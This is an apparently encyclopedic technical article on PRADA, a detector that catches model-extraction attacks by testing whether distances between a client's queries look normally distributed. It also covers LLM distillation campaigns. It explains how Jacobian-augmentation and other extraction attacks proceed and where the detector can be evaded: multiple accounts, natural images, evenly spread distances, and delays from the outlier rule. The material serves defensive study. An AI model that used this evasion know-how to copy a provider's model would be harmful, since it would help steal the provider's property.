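# Distance normality tests for detecting model extraction queries

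## Model extraction and the idea of watching a client's queries

A distance normality test is a way to detect model extraction, in which an attacker copies a machine-learning model by sending it many inputs, collecting the answers and training a second model to give the same ones. The test measures how far each new input from a client lies from that client's earlier inputs, and it raises an alarm when those distances stop following the bell curve of a normal distribution. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *PRADA* and tried it on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) calls PRADA the best-known detector that works from a client's query history.

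The model under attack, the target model, usually sits behind a prediction API, an interface through which outsiders send inputs and receive outputs without seeing the model's parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out models this way, typically for a fee per query. A model can also be stored on a phone or in a car, where security hardware prevents access to the model file but the device still has to answer queries. The answer may be a bare label, such as "stop sign", or a probability for each class.

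*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) says that extraction is tempting because a leading model is expensive to train and cheap to query. Much more money is at stake now than in the first experiments on digits. With language models, extraction is usually called distillation, a word that also covers the legitimate practice of training a small model on the outputs of one's own larger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to three AI laboratories more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later that year, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which urges American companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts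 and behaviour.

### What a copy is good for

The attacker's copy, called the substitute model, has two main uses. One is to get predictions without paying for them, or to sell them in competition with the owner. The other is to prepare attacks on the target itself. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as a picture of a traffic sign with slightly altered pixels. These changes are much easier to find when the attacker can inspect the model's internals and compute how each pixel affects the output. The attacker therefore works them out on the substitute and sends the altered picture to the target, hoping that the target misclassifies it too.

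Each use has its own measure of success. For the first it is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same label:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} I\big(F'(x) = F(x)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the target, $F'$ is the substitute, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $I$ equals 1 when the two models' labels match and 0 when they differ. If they give the same label to 930 of 1,000 test images, agreement is 93%. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, write the same quantity as one minus the share of mismatches.

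Agreement differs from accuracy because it is measured against the target's answers, so an 8 that both models read as a 3 counts as a match. Juuti and colleagues replace the plain share of matching answers with a macro-averaged F-score, which is the mean of the scores for each class, so that a rare traffic sign weighs as much as a common one. The choice of test inputs matters even more. Some papers measure agreement on inputs drawn uniformly at random from all possible inputs, which for an image classifier means pictures of noise. In the experiments of Juuti and colleagues, the attack with the best agreement on noise reached only 6.3% on real digits, so its copy would be of little use for reading them.

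The measure for the second use is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the target. If the attacker prepares 100 altered digits and the target misclassifies 40 of them, transferability is 40%. Papers report a non-targeted version, where any wrong label counts, and a targeted version, where the target has to give the wrong label the attacker chose. The targeted version is normally harder.

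An owner who returns only labels and hides the probabilities makes adversarial examples somewhat harder to craft but barely hinders the copying of predictions. Juuti and colleagues trained substitute models on labels alone and on full probabilities, and the probabilities raised agreement by at most 3 percentage points. The effect on transferability was larger. With 50 real images per class, targeted transferability on traffic signs was 35% with probabilities and 25% with labels alone. The limited protection from hiding probabilities is a large part of the case for watching the queries instead.

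### How the copying proceeds

Most extraction attacks on neural networks fit one loop, which Juuti and colleagues set out as a general procedure:

1. The attacker gathers some initial inputs, the seed samples. Often these are a few real images for each class.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and stores each one with the label that comes back.
3. The attacker picks a network architecture and training settings, and trains a first substitute on the stored pairs.
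4. With the help of this rough substitute, the attacker computes new inputs, or synthetic queries, and sends them to the target for labels.
5. The attacker adds the new pairs to the old ones, retrains the substitute and goes back to the fourth step, until the query budget runs out.

The rough substitute makes the loop efficient because it gives the attacker a first estimate of the boundaries between classes, and the next batch of queries can target the regions where that estimate is least certain. The number of queries still grows quickly. If each round produces one new input for every old one, 100 seed samples become 102,400 queries after ten rounds, and only about one in a thousand of these is a real image.

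Attackers would like to send fewer queries, because queries cost money, a long stream of them attracts attention, and someone without real images may be unable to run an attack that needs many of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack that needs many queries also gives the defender time to catch it before the substitute model is finished.

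### Where the queries come from

Attacks differ most in the fourth step, and PRADA's record divides along the same line.

Some attackers start from a few natural samples and perturb them. They usually use Jacobian augmentation, which moves each earlier image a fixed step in a direction computed from the substitute model. A cruder variant shifts the colours at random. In both cases the new query is a modified copy of an old one, and the attacker chooses the distance between the two.

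Other attackers send random noise or program-generated images instead of natural data. An early attack by Tramèr and colleagues, in the form that Juuti and colleagues tested, uses random points for a quarter of its queries. It finds the rest by searching along lines for the substitute's class boundaries.

The remaining option is to send unaltered photographs from a public dataset. This is called a natural-image attack, and Knockoff Nets is the standard example. An attacker with a large enough collection can skip most of the loop, label all the images in one pass and train once. The images need not show the things the target was built to recognise. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) lists widely available images as the natural choice for an attacker who does not know what the target's training data looked like.

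Juuti and colleagues knew of natural-image attacks but set them aside. They assumed an attacker who has only a few real samples and must synthesize the rest. That is reasonable for some targets, such as classifiers of medical scans, because an outsider cannot easily find thousands of scans. It is much less reasonable for a classifier of everyday objects. Their own results suggest that an attacker would prefer real images when they are available, because synthetic queries improved agreement less efficiently than natural ones did. A year later, *DAWN*, which shares three authors with the PRADA paper, acknowledged that the distance test protects only against synthetic queries.

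### One query and a thousand

A stateless detector examines each query in isolation. It might check whether an image resembles the target's training data or shows signs of being an adversarial example. Juuti and colleagues objected that such a filter may raise many false alarms, because honest clients often send queries unlike the training data. The filter also cannot detect an attacker who sends ordinary photographs.

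A stateful detector records a client's queries and scores each new query against the earlier ones. A client here means one account or device whose queries the provider monitors together. The record lets the detector use relations between queries as evidence, which a detector without memory cannot do. For example, one slightly distorted picture of a stop sign could come from a dirty lens, but a thousand pictures, each at precisely the same distance from an earlier one, could hardly come from any lens, even though each would pass as a dirty-lens picture on its own.

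The same holds for text. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt in which the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive, all aimed at one narrow ability. In Anthropic's case, they came through hundreds of coordinated accounts. The usual monitor keeps a separate record for each account, so each record would have contained only a small part of the pattern. PRADA keeps its records this way, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can evade it.

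Other stateful monitors came before PRADA. Kesarwani and colleagues estimated how much each client had learned about a decision tree, either by training another tree on the client's queries or by adding up how much of the input space the queries covered. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) adapted a defence from digital watermarking and counted the queries that fell close to the tree's class boundaries. Both methods rely on the fact that a decision tree divides its input space into simple regions. Juuti and colleagues argue that they fail for deep networks, whose boundaries curve through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

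### The wager behind PRADA

PRADA avoids the problem by ignoring the boundaries and examining only the distances between queries, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals or training data. It relies on the fact that the distance between two points picked at random in a bounded space, such as a cube, follows a nearly normal distribution. Inputs to a classifier also lie in a bounded space, since every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value.

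Juuti and colleagues expect a benign client to query in a "natural and consistent manner", so that the distances between its inputs are also close to normally distributed. They expect an attacker's distances to look quite different, because the attacker mixes a few natural images with many synthetic ones and deliberately sets the spacing of the synthetic ones. A fixed step size should produce a spike, with far too many queries at one distance from their neighbours. PRADA uses a standard statistical test to score how close a set of distances is to normal, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

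The geometry does not prove that distances between benign queries are normally distributed, or that distances between an attacker's queries are not. It concerns points picked at random, and clients do not ordinarily send random points to a traffic-sign classifier. A car approaching a sign sends a run of nearly identical pictures and then jumps to the next sign, so the distances between its queries are not obviously normal even though the car is a benign client. An attacker who sends public photographs does not set the distances between them, so those distances may not be abnormal. Whether benign clients look normal and whether attackers look abnormal are therefore separate empirical questions, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other.

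Papers on model extraction use the name PRADA for both a detector and a set of attacks. Juuti and colleagues presented the two in the same paper but gave the name only to the detector. Some later papers use it for the attacks. *DAWN*, for example, proposes a watermarking scheme that deliberately returns a few wrong answers so that a stolen copy carries proof of its origin, and it tests the scheme against the "PRADA attack". In that paper, the 95% that Szyller and colleagues report for PRADA on handwritten digits is the test accuracy of a stolen model, not a detection rate.

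## How the distance normality test is computed

For each query a client sends, PRADA computes the distance to the nearest comparable earlier query. It collects these distances in a list and, once the list is long enough, tests it for normality after every further query.

### From a query to an alarm

For each client, the detector keeps a list of distances, $D$. It also keeps three records for each class $c$ that the target can output. The growing set $G_c$ contains the past queries that serve as points of comparison. The list $D_{G_c}$ contains the minimum distance that each of those queries had when it arrived. The storage threshold $T_c$ determines how far a new query must lie from the others to join the set. Juuti and colleagues give the procedure as their Algorithm 3. When a query $x$ arrives, it runs as follows:

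1. The target model classifies $x$, and the detector takes the predicted label as the class $c$.
2. If $G_c$ is empty, the detector stores $x$ there, writes a 0 in $D_{G_c}$ and sets $T_c$ to 0. This query adds nothing to $D$.
3. Otherwise, the detector measures the distance from $x$ to every query in $G_c$ and keeps the smallest one, the minimum distance $d_{min}$.
4. It appends $d_{min}$ to $D$.
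5. If $d_{min}$ is greater than $T_c$, it also stores $x$ in $G_c$, appends $d_{min}$ to $D_{G_c}$ and updates the storage threshold:

$$T_c \leftarrow \max\big(T_c,\ \text{mean}(D_{G_c}) - \text{std}(D_{G_c})\big)$$

6. If $D$ holds more than 100 distances, the detector copies it, drops from the copy any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$ on what remains. It raises an alarm if $W$ is below the detection threshold $\delta$.

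The owner decides how to respond to an alarm. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the client. A less conspicuous option is to return the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker thinks a query has crossed a class boundary when it has not.

Suppose a client sends five images to a digit classifier, and the target reads every one of them as a 4:

| Query | Minimum distance | Added to $D$ | Stored in $G_c$ | $T_c$ afterwards |
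|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | nothing | yes, with distance 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | yes | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | 1.04 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | yes | 1.04 |

After the third query, $D_{G_c}$ contains 0, 6 and 5. Their mean is 3.67 and their standard deviation is 2.62, so the storage threshold becomes 1.04. The fourth query is 0.9 from a stored image, which is below the threshold, so the detector doesn't store it, but its distance still counts in the normality test. The fifth query would lower the mean minus the standard deviation to 0.64, but the threshold stays at 1.04 because the maximum in the formula prevents it from ever falling.

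These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of values, but many statistics programs divide by one less. With that version, the threshold would be 0.45 after the third query, and the detector would store the fourth image too. The difference becomes small once a class has a few dozen stored queries.

PRADA cannot detect very short attacks, because its test starts only once $D$ contains 101 distances. The first query in each class adds nothing to $D$, so a client who has sent images from all ten digit classes reaches 101 distances at the 111th query. For the traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes, the test can start as late as the 144th query.

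The paper writes $D$ as a set, which holds each value only once. A literal implementation would therefore delete the repeated distances that reveal an attacker, so a working one has to keep a list. The list will also record an honest client's repetitions. For example, an app that resends the same picture after a lost connection adds a zero each time, if the picture is in the growing set.

The label in step 1 is the one the target assigns, even if it is wrong. If an attacker slightly alters a 4 and the target classifies the result as a 9, the detector compares it with the stored 9s, not the original 4. An attack that pushes images across class boundaries can therefore produce two groups of distances, short ones where the label stayed the same and long ones where it changed.

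In their first draft, Juuti and colleagues saw this dependence on the label as a protection, because an attacker who doesn't know a query's class before sending it can't know which stored images the detector will use. This protection weakens as the attack progresses, because a substitute model that agrees with the target 95% of the time lets the attacker predict most labels in advance.

### The growing set and its cost

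The growing set is older than the normality test. The draft version of PRADA did not examine the distribution of distances at all. It tracked how quickly a client's growing sets filled up, by comparing the share of the latest 25 queries that had entered them, $g_{new}$, with the share for the 25 before, $g_{old}$:

$$r = \frac{|g_{new} - g_{old}|}{\max(g_{new},\, g_{old},\, 0.0001)}$$

The detector raised an alarm when $r$ exceeded 0.75. For example, if 20 of the earlier 25 queries had entered the sets and only 4 of the latest 25 did, $r$ would be 0.8. The idea was that synthetic images lie so close to their originals that most of their distances fall below the storage threshold, so the sets abruptly stop growing. In the final version, the sets only supply points of comparison, and the detector bases its alarm on the distances.

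The growing set of stored queries affects the distances that PRADA tests. If an attacker makes ten variants of one stored image and all ten fall below the threshold, PRADA doesn't store them, so it measures each variant only against the images already stored. The ten distances can then be nearly identical, which produces a spike in the distribution. If PRADA stored every query, later variants might be closer to earlier ones than to the original, and the distances would be more spread out. This can still happen with the threshold, because PRADA stores variants made with a large enough step.

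Keeping only some of the queries also saves memory. Juuti and colleagues estimated how much memory the detector needs for a benign client that sends 6,000 queries. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, it kept 3,374 images, which took 1.9 MB. For digits from US postal mail, it kept 1,804 images, which took 1.0 MB. Traffic signs are larger colour images, so they needed more memory, 28 MB for German signs and 30 MB for Belgian ones, with roughly half the queries stored. An attacker's queries take less memory, about 55 kB for digits and 3.2 MB for signs, because the detector stops storing them once it raises the alarm.

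Juuti and colleagues considered this memory use acceptable, since a server with a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes. A phone or car has a single client, so it needs little memory. The test is harder to scale to a large public service, where a million accounts at 30 MB each would need 30 terabytes. Images are also larger now. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, takes about 150 kB uncompressed, so storing 3,000 of them would take 450 MB for one client.

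Computation is a smaller burden because the detector compares each new query only with stored queries of the same class. By the end of the MNIST client's 6,000 queries, each new query requires about 340 comparisons.

### Measuring distance

For images, PRADA uses the Euclidean or $L^2$ distance. It subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

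$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k} (x_k - y_k)^2}$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves it $\sqrt{784 \times 0.01} = 2.8$, no matter which pixels get lighter and which get darker. An attacker who always changes every pixel by the same amount therefore produces images at the same distance from their originals, unless some pixels hit the limits of the scale.

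This distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Shifting a handwritten digit two pixels to the left can make the $L^2$ distance large because the strokes no longer overlap, though a person would hardly notice the change. PRADA can still use this distance as long as honest clients' distances follow a regular pattern and attackers' distances break it.

According to Juuti and colleagues, PRADA also works with other distance measures. For images, they name the other $L^p$ norms, which raise the pixel differences to a different power, and structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns. They suggest decibels for audio and the $L^1$ norm, the sum of absolute differences, for malware. For text, later work on language models uses distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Benign distances are distributed differently under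 each measure, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't simply be reused for another.

### What W measures

The Shapiro-Wilk test sorts the values from smallest to largest and compares them with the positions that a sorted sample of the same size from a normal distribution would have on average. If the two sequences rise together in a straight line, the data look normal. With $n$ distances in sorted order $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the statistic is

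$$W = \frac{b^2}{S}, \quad \text{where } b = \sum_{i} a_i\, x_{(i)} \ \text{ and } \ S = \sum_{i} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The coefficients $a_i$ depend only on $n$ and come from the means and covariances of sorted normal samples. The outermost values get the largest coefficients in absolute value. For seven values, *The Shapiro-Wilk and Related Tests for Normality* (2015), a set of course notes, lists 0.6233 for the largest value, then 0.3031, 0.1401 and 0 for the middle one. The three smallest values have the same coefficients with a minus sign.

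For the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the numerator is $5.23^2$ and the denominator is 28, so $W$ is 0.978. If six distances are 1 and the seventh is 7, $W$ is 0.453, the lowest value possible for seven distances.

The coefficients add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, so $W$ equals the squared correlation between the sorted data and the coefficients. The R Core Team's code for the statistics language R computes it that way. In large samples, the coefficients are nearly proportional to the quantiles of a normal distribution, so $W$ is close to the squared correlation between the sorted data and those quantiles.

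Scaling all the distances by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change $W$. PRADA therefore responds only to the shape of the distribution, not to how far apart a client's queries are overall.

The correlation also shows what values of $W$ to expect from a long stream of queries. If the distances come from a distribution with quantile function $Q$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then as $n$ grows $W$ approaches

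$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\int_0^1 Q(u)\,\Phi^{-1}(u)\,du\right)^2$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For distances spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the integral is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$ and the variance is $1/12$, which makes $W$ equal to $3/\pi$. For distances that take only two values, with a share $p$ at one of them, the limit is $\varphi(z)^2 / (p(1-p))$. Here $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve and $z$ is the point that cuts off a share $p$ of its area.

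| Distribution of the distances | $W$ in a large sample |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 |
| Uniform | $3/\pi \approx 0.955$ |
| Two values, half the distances at each | $2/\pi \approx 0.637$ |
| Two values, split 90 to 10 | about 0.34 |

Juuti and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.95 and 0.96 on the digit model. A completely flat distribution passes at 0.95 and fails at 0.96, although it is clearly not normal. PRADA is much more sensitive to clumps, and distances that form two tight groups score far below any threshold in the paper.

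Step 6 complicates this by removing outliers. If a small share $p$ of the distances has one value and the rest have another, the smaller group lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean. This equals 3 when $p$ is one tenth, so the 90/10 split in the table is at the edge of what PRADA keeps, and it would remove a smaller group before the test. Real distances have some spread, which makes the cut-off less sharp, but the rule can still discard the first distances from an attack that follows a long, regular history.

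One result in the paper fits this. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues changes its strategy after 5,000 queries, and on the digit model PRADA detected it at query 5,560, about when the new distances would pass a tenth of the total. Raising $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.96 didn't speed up detection, as expected if the outlier rule caused the delay. On the traffic-sign model, PRADA detected the attack only 20 queries after the change, so the rule does not always cause a delay.

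### A fixed threshold is not a significance test

Statisticians usually use $W$ to decide whether a sample could have come from a normal distribution. They calculate how often normal data would produce a $W$ at least as low as the one observed, and reject normality if the answer is, say, less than 5%. The critical value depends on the sample size, because $W$ gets closer to 1 for normal data as the sample grows. An approximation by the statistician Patrick Royston handles samples of up to 5,000 values. It relies on the fact that the logarithm of $1 - W$ is itself roughly normal, as Real Statistics' *Shapiro-Wilk Expanded Test* explains. The coefficients in the R code give these 5% critical values:

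| Number of distances | 5% critical value of $W$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 |

PRADA uses the same $\delta$ however many distances a client has. Two clients could both have a $W$ of 0.96, one from 100 distances and the other from 1,000. By Royston's approximation, normal data would give a $W$ that low about 0.4% of the time with 100 distances and almost never with 1,000. The evidence against normality is much stronger for the second client, but PRADA treats both alike because its test depends only on the size of the deviation.

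A constant threshold $\delta$ suits this purpose better than a significance test because it tolerates small departures from normality however many queries a client sends. The Shapiro-Wilk test is consistent, which means that the chance of rejecting any non-normal distribution approaches 100% as the sample grows. No real client's distances are exactly normal, so a significance test would eventually flag every client who kept sending queries.

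With a constant $\delta$ such as 0.95, the owner can't derive the false positive rate from theory and has to measure how often an honest client's $W$ falls below $\delta$ by running the detector on traffic known to be benign. A constant $\delta$ also misses some attacks however long they run. If an attacker's distances are uniformly spread, $W$ settles near 0.955, which is above the 0.95 threshold, so a longer attack becomes no easier to detect.

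Published significance levels do not apply to PRADA's data because they assume independent values and a single test. PRADA measures the distances of many queries from the same stored image, so the values are not independent. It also repeats the test after every query, which makes a low $W$ more likely to occur at some point.

R's Shapiro-Wilk function stops with an error above 5,000 values. NAG, which publishes a commercial library of numerical routines, warns that its own version may be inaccurate above that size and that $W$ is very sensitive to ties. This sensitivity helps PRADA detect attacks with a fixed step, which produce many near-ties, but it also makes PRADA more likely to flag an honest client that sends repeated images.

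Juuti and colleagues considered two alternatives to the Shapiro-Wilk test. The Anderson-Darling test compares the data's cumulative distribution with that of a normal curve and gives extra weight to the tails. The K-squared test combines skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, with kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. They chose Shapiro-Wilk because its statistic, $W$, differed most between attack and benign queries, and because it was the most powerful test in an earlier comparison of normality tests. The first reason depends on the attacks in their paper, and another test might have shown the largest difference with other attacks.

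$W$ also suits a detector with a constant threshold because it stays between 0 and 1. The Anderson-Darling and K-squared statistics generally grow with sample size when the data aren't normal, so a constant threshold on either would become stricter with every query a client sent.

### Does geometry predict a bell curve?

PRADA justifies the test with a result about the distance between two random points in a bounded space. One of its two references for this result is *The Probability Distribution of the Distance Between Two Random Points* (Philip, 2007), which derives the exact distribution for a rectangular box. In a cube with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.66, and the probability density is a long formula in three pieces. Philip does not compare this distribution with a normal one. His method also stops at three dimensions, because in four it leads to integrals he could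 not solve, while an MNIST digit is a point in 784 dimensions.

The argument for normality is stronger in high-dimensional spaces. The squared distance between two points is a sum of one term per coordinate, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. *Entropy of Random Geometric Graphs in High and Low Dimensions* (Baker and Dettmann, 2025) sets out this result for cubes. When the points are uniformly random, each term has a mean of $1/6$ and a variance of $7/180$. Distances between images of 784 random pixels therefore average about 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. The images are almost equally far from one another, and the small differences in distance are close to normal.

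The theorem requires coordinates that are independent and identically distributed. Baker and Dettmann think this is reasonable once data has been preprocessed and useful features selected, but PRADA works with the images themselves. In a scanned digit, the corner pixels are nearly always black, and a pixel in the middle of a stroke usually has bright neighbours. The sum therefore has far fewer independent terms than the image has pixels.

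Even in the ideal case, distances that share a point are not independent. Baker and Dettmann's figures imply a correlation of $1/7$ between the distance from A to B and the distance from A to C.

A more serious problem is that PRADA records the smallest distance from a new query to a set of queries, not the distance between two random queries, and minima are distributed differently from typical values. *PRIVET* (2025), which applies extreme value theory to nearest-neighbour distances, shows that with enough points these distances follow a Weibull distribution. Its shape depends on $m$, the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and its scale shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$, where $N$ is the number of points. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) also notes that the distance to the nearest neighbours tends to fall as a dataset grows.

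The typical minimum distance falls as the growing set expands, even if the client keeps sending the same kind of image. If images of one digit vary in ten dimensions, it falls by 37% as the set expands from 10 images to 1,000. The storage threshold slows this decline, because fewer new images enter the set as distances shrink, but does not stop it. The list $D$ therefore contains both the longer early distances and the shorter later ones. It also pools all the classes, and some vary more than others. Handwritten 1s, for instance, tend to resemble each other more than 2s do.

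A Weibull distribution can still look fairly normal. It is nearly symmetric when $m$ is between 3 and 4, and with $m = 2$, $W$ approaches about 0.97 in large samples. As $m$ becomes very large, the distribution develops a long tail of short distances and the limit drops to 0.94, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of either 0.95 or 0.96. PRADA removes outliers, which cuts off part of this tail and brings $W$ back up to about 0.97. Benign minimum distances could therefore pass the test without being normal, because the threshold is loose enough to admit other single-peaked distributions.

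Juuti and colleagues found empirically that distances between benign queries are close to normally distributed, and they list this as an assumption in the slides for their 2019 conference talk. Their measurements supported it well for digits, where a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms. For traffic signs, they had to lower the threshold to 0.87 to avoid false alarms.

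## Jacobian augmentation and other synthetic attacks on digit and sign classifiers

Juuti and colleagues measured how quickly PRADA detects four attacks that generate most or all of their queries synthetically. Two of the attacks came from earlier papers, and the team built the other two. The distance test is best suited to detecting Jacobian augmentation. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method as a way to fool a remote classifier whose internals the attacker can't see.

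### A step of fixed size

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only a small set of images and sees only the labels the target returns. Their main target was a digit classifier that MetaMind trained and hosted. The substitute model could be inaccurate as long as its class boundaries lay roughly where the target's did, so that adversarial examples made on the substitute would also fool the target. The team first tried training substitutes on random noise, but these failed to learn, so it then started from real digits and altered them.

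The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how much each output of a model changes when each pixel changes. For an image $x$ that the target labels $c$, the attacker takes the row for class $c$ from the substitute $F'$ and computes

$$x_{new} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial F'_c(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each derivative but discards its size, so a pixel with a large derivative and a pixel with a tiny one both change by exactly $\lambda$. Papernot and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

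The attacker does this for every image collected so far, including the synthetic ones, so the set doubles each round. A hundred seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. In the attack on MetaMind, a substitute that began with 150 MNIST test digits classified 81.2% of the remaining test digits correctly, and one that began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67.0%. MetaMind's classifier misclassified up to 84% of the adversarial examples made on the first substitute.

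Papernot and colleagues knew that such growth might exceed a quota or alert a defender, so they proposed doubling the set for a few rounds and then augmenting only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. Starting from 100 images, an attacker who doubles the set for three rounds and then adds 400 images in each of the next three sends 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 for six rounds of doubling. This helps the attacker stay under a volume limit but not evade a distance test, since each new image is still one step from the image it was made from.

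Papernot's printed formula uses the derivative of the substitute's output for class $c$, so its step makes the substitute more confident in that label. The version that Juuti and colleagues describe uses the derivative of the training loss, which for the usual loss function points in the opposite direction, towards the boundary with another class. Both steps have the same length, but the second is more likely to change the label.

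### Why the distances pile up

With $n$ pixels, the new image lies $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ from its parent. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and $\lambda = 0.1$, this distance is $0.1 \times 28 = 2.8$ for every digit in every round. Juuti and colleagues scaled pixel values to the range −1 to 1, which doubles the distance to 5.6 but leaves $W$ unchanged.

Clipping makes the distances shorter and less uniform. The attacker has to cut any value that leaves the permitted range, and most pixels in a scanned digit are already black and can't get darker. Juuti and colleagues made adversarial digits with a single signed step of 64/255 of the brightness range, which on their scale would move an image 14.1 if no pixel hit a limit. The average distance they measured was 9.2, about a third less. The same proportional reduction would shorten Papernot's 2.8 to about 1.8.

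The spike remains even when the number of changed pixels varies, because the distance grows only with the square root of that number. If 38% of the pixels change in one digit and 48% in another, their distances are 1.7 and 1.9. Distances between natural digits vary far more.

When a synthetic image is classified differently from the image it was made from, PRADA measures its distance to the stored images of its new class. The resulting distance therefore falls outside the spike in the distance distribution and is similar to the distance between two natural digits.

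On digits, the target should give few synthetic images a different label from their parent image in the first round. Even after ten rounds of training, the signed step of 64/255 changed the target's label for only 24% of digits. Papernot's step is less than half as large, and the first substitute, trained on about a hundred images, approximates the target's boundaries poorly.

Later rounds can add a spike at or near zero to the distance distribution. When a child has just crossed the substitute's boundary, its gradient points back toward its parent, so the next step may produce a point back at the parent. Juuti and colleagues illustrated this with a toy classifier of two-dimensional points, where the basic method produced no new points after its first step. If the substitute barely changes between rounds, an attacker sends many near-duplicates, and PRADA records distances close to zero.

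### Line search, colour shifts and random targets

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) describes an attack that queries random points, then uses a line search to find class boundaries. Two random 784-pixel images with different labels are typically about 11.4 apart. Their midpoint is 5.7 from each, so whichever of the two labels it gets, its distance to the image with the same label is 5.7. The search then halves the interval that contains the boundary and repeats.

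These distances vary far more than those of the random phase, where the images are all nearly the same distance apart, within a band a few tenths wide. That band also sets the storage threshold, so PRADA doesn't store the closer points from the line search and measures the distance from each new one to the two ends of the line. The resulting distances can fall almost anywhere below 11.4.

The search also gets little useful information on images, because a classifier gives nearly all noise the same label. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*, sent uniform noise to a digit classifier, which labelled 96% of it as 6s and never assigned seven of the ten labels. A substitute trained on those answers learns almost nothing about the other digits, which helps explain the attack's 6.3% agreement on real digits. On signs, agreement was only 0.2%.

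COLOR, one of the two attacks that Juuti and colleagues built, makes queries by randomly shifting each colour channel of a traffic sign up or down, without using the substitute. The shift is the same for every pixel in a channel. If all three channels move by a full step of 0.1, a 32 by 32 pixel sign lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.5$ from its parent, the same distance as with Jacobian augmentation. Distances may vary more after clipping, because darkening a dark photograph changes few of its pixels.

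The other new attack, T-RND, pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class. It does this in several small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. A pixel may get lighter in one step and darker in the next, so its total change can be anything up to the limit of 64/255. This makes the distance from the parent image less regular than with a single signed step. Both new attacks quadruple the query set each round.

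### Replaying the attacks

Juuti and colleagues replayed the saved queries from their attack experiments to the target model one at a time, in the original order, and ran PRADA after each one. The target models classified digits from MNIST and German traffic signs from GTSRB. Every attacker except Tramèr's had ten seed samples per class, or 100 digits and 430 signs in total.

| Attack | Change of strategy, digits | Alarm, digits ($\delta = 0.96$) | Change of strategy, signs | Alarm, signs ($\delta = 0.87$) |
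|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | after 100 queries | 120 | after 430 queries | 430 |
| T-RND | after 100 | 130 | after 430 | none |
| COLOR | not run | not run | after 430 | 550 |
| Tramèr | after 5,000 | 5,560 | after 5,000 | 5,020 |

The alarms follow the change from natural or random queries to computed ones. On digits, PRADA can't raise an alarm before about the 111th query, and it detected Jacobian augmentation within about ten queries of that point.

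A rough calculation shows why so few synthetic images are enough for detection. A hundred seeds from ten classes put 90 distances in the list. If these are normally distributed and every synthetic image adds a distance 2.5 standard deviations below their mean, the large-sample formula for $W$ gives about 0.965 after 11 synthetic images and about 0.94 after 20. The statistic therefore falls below both thresholds, 0.96 and 0.95, between those two points. PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries with either threshold.

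By the same arithmetic, detection should be slower on the sign classifier, where the seeds supply 387 distances and each synthetic distance has less effect. The results for COLOR fit this prediction. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA detected the attack after 120 synthetic queries, which by then supplied nearly a quarter of the distances. It needed 50 synthetic queries at a threshold of 0.90 and 10 at 0.94.

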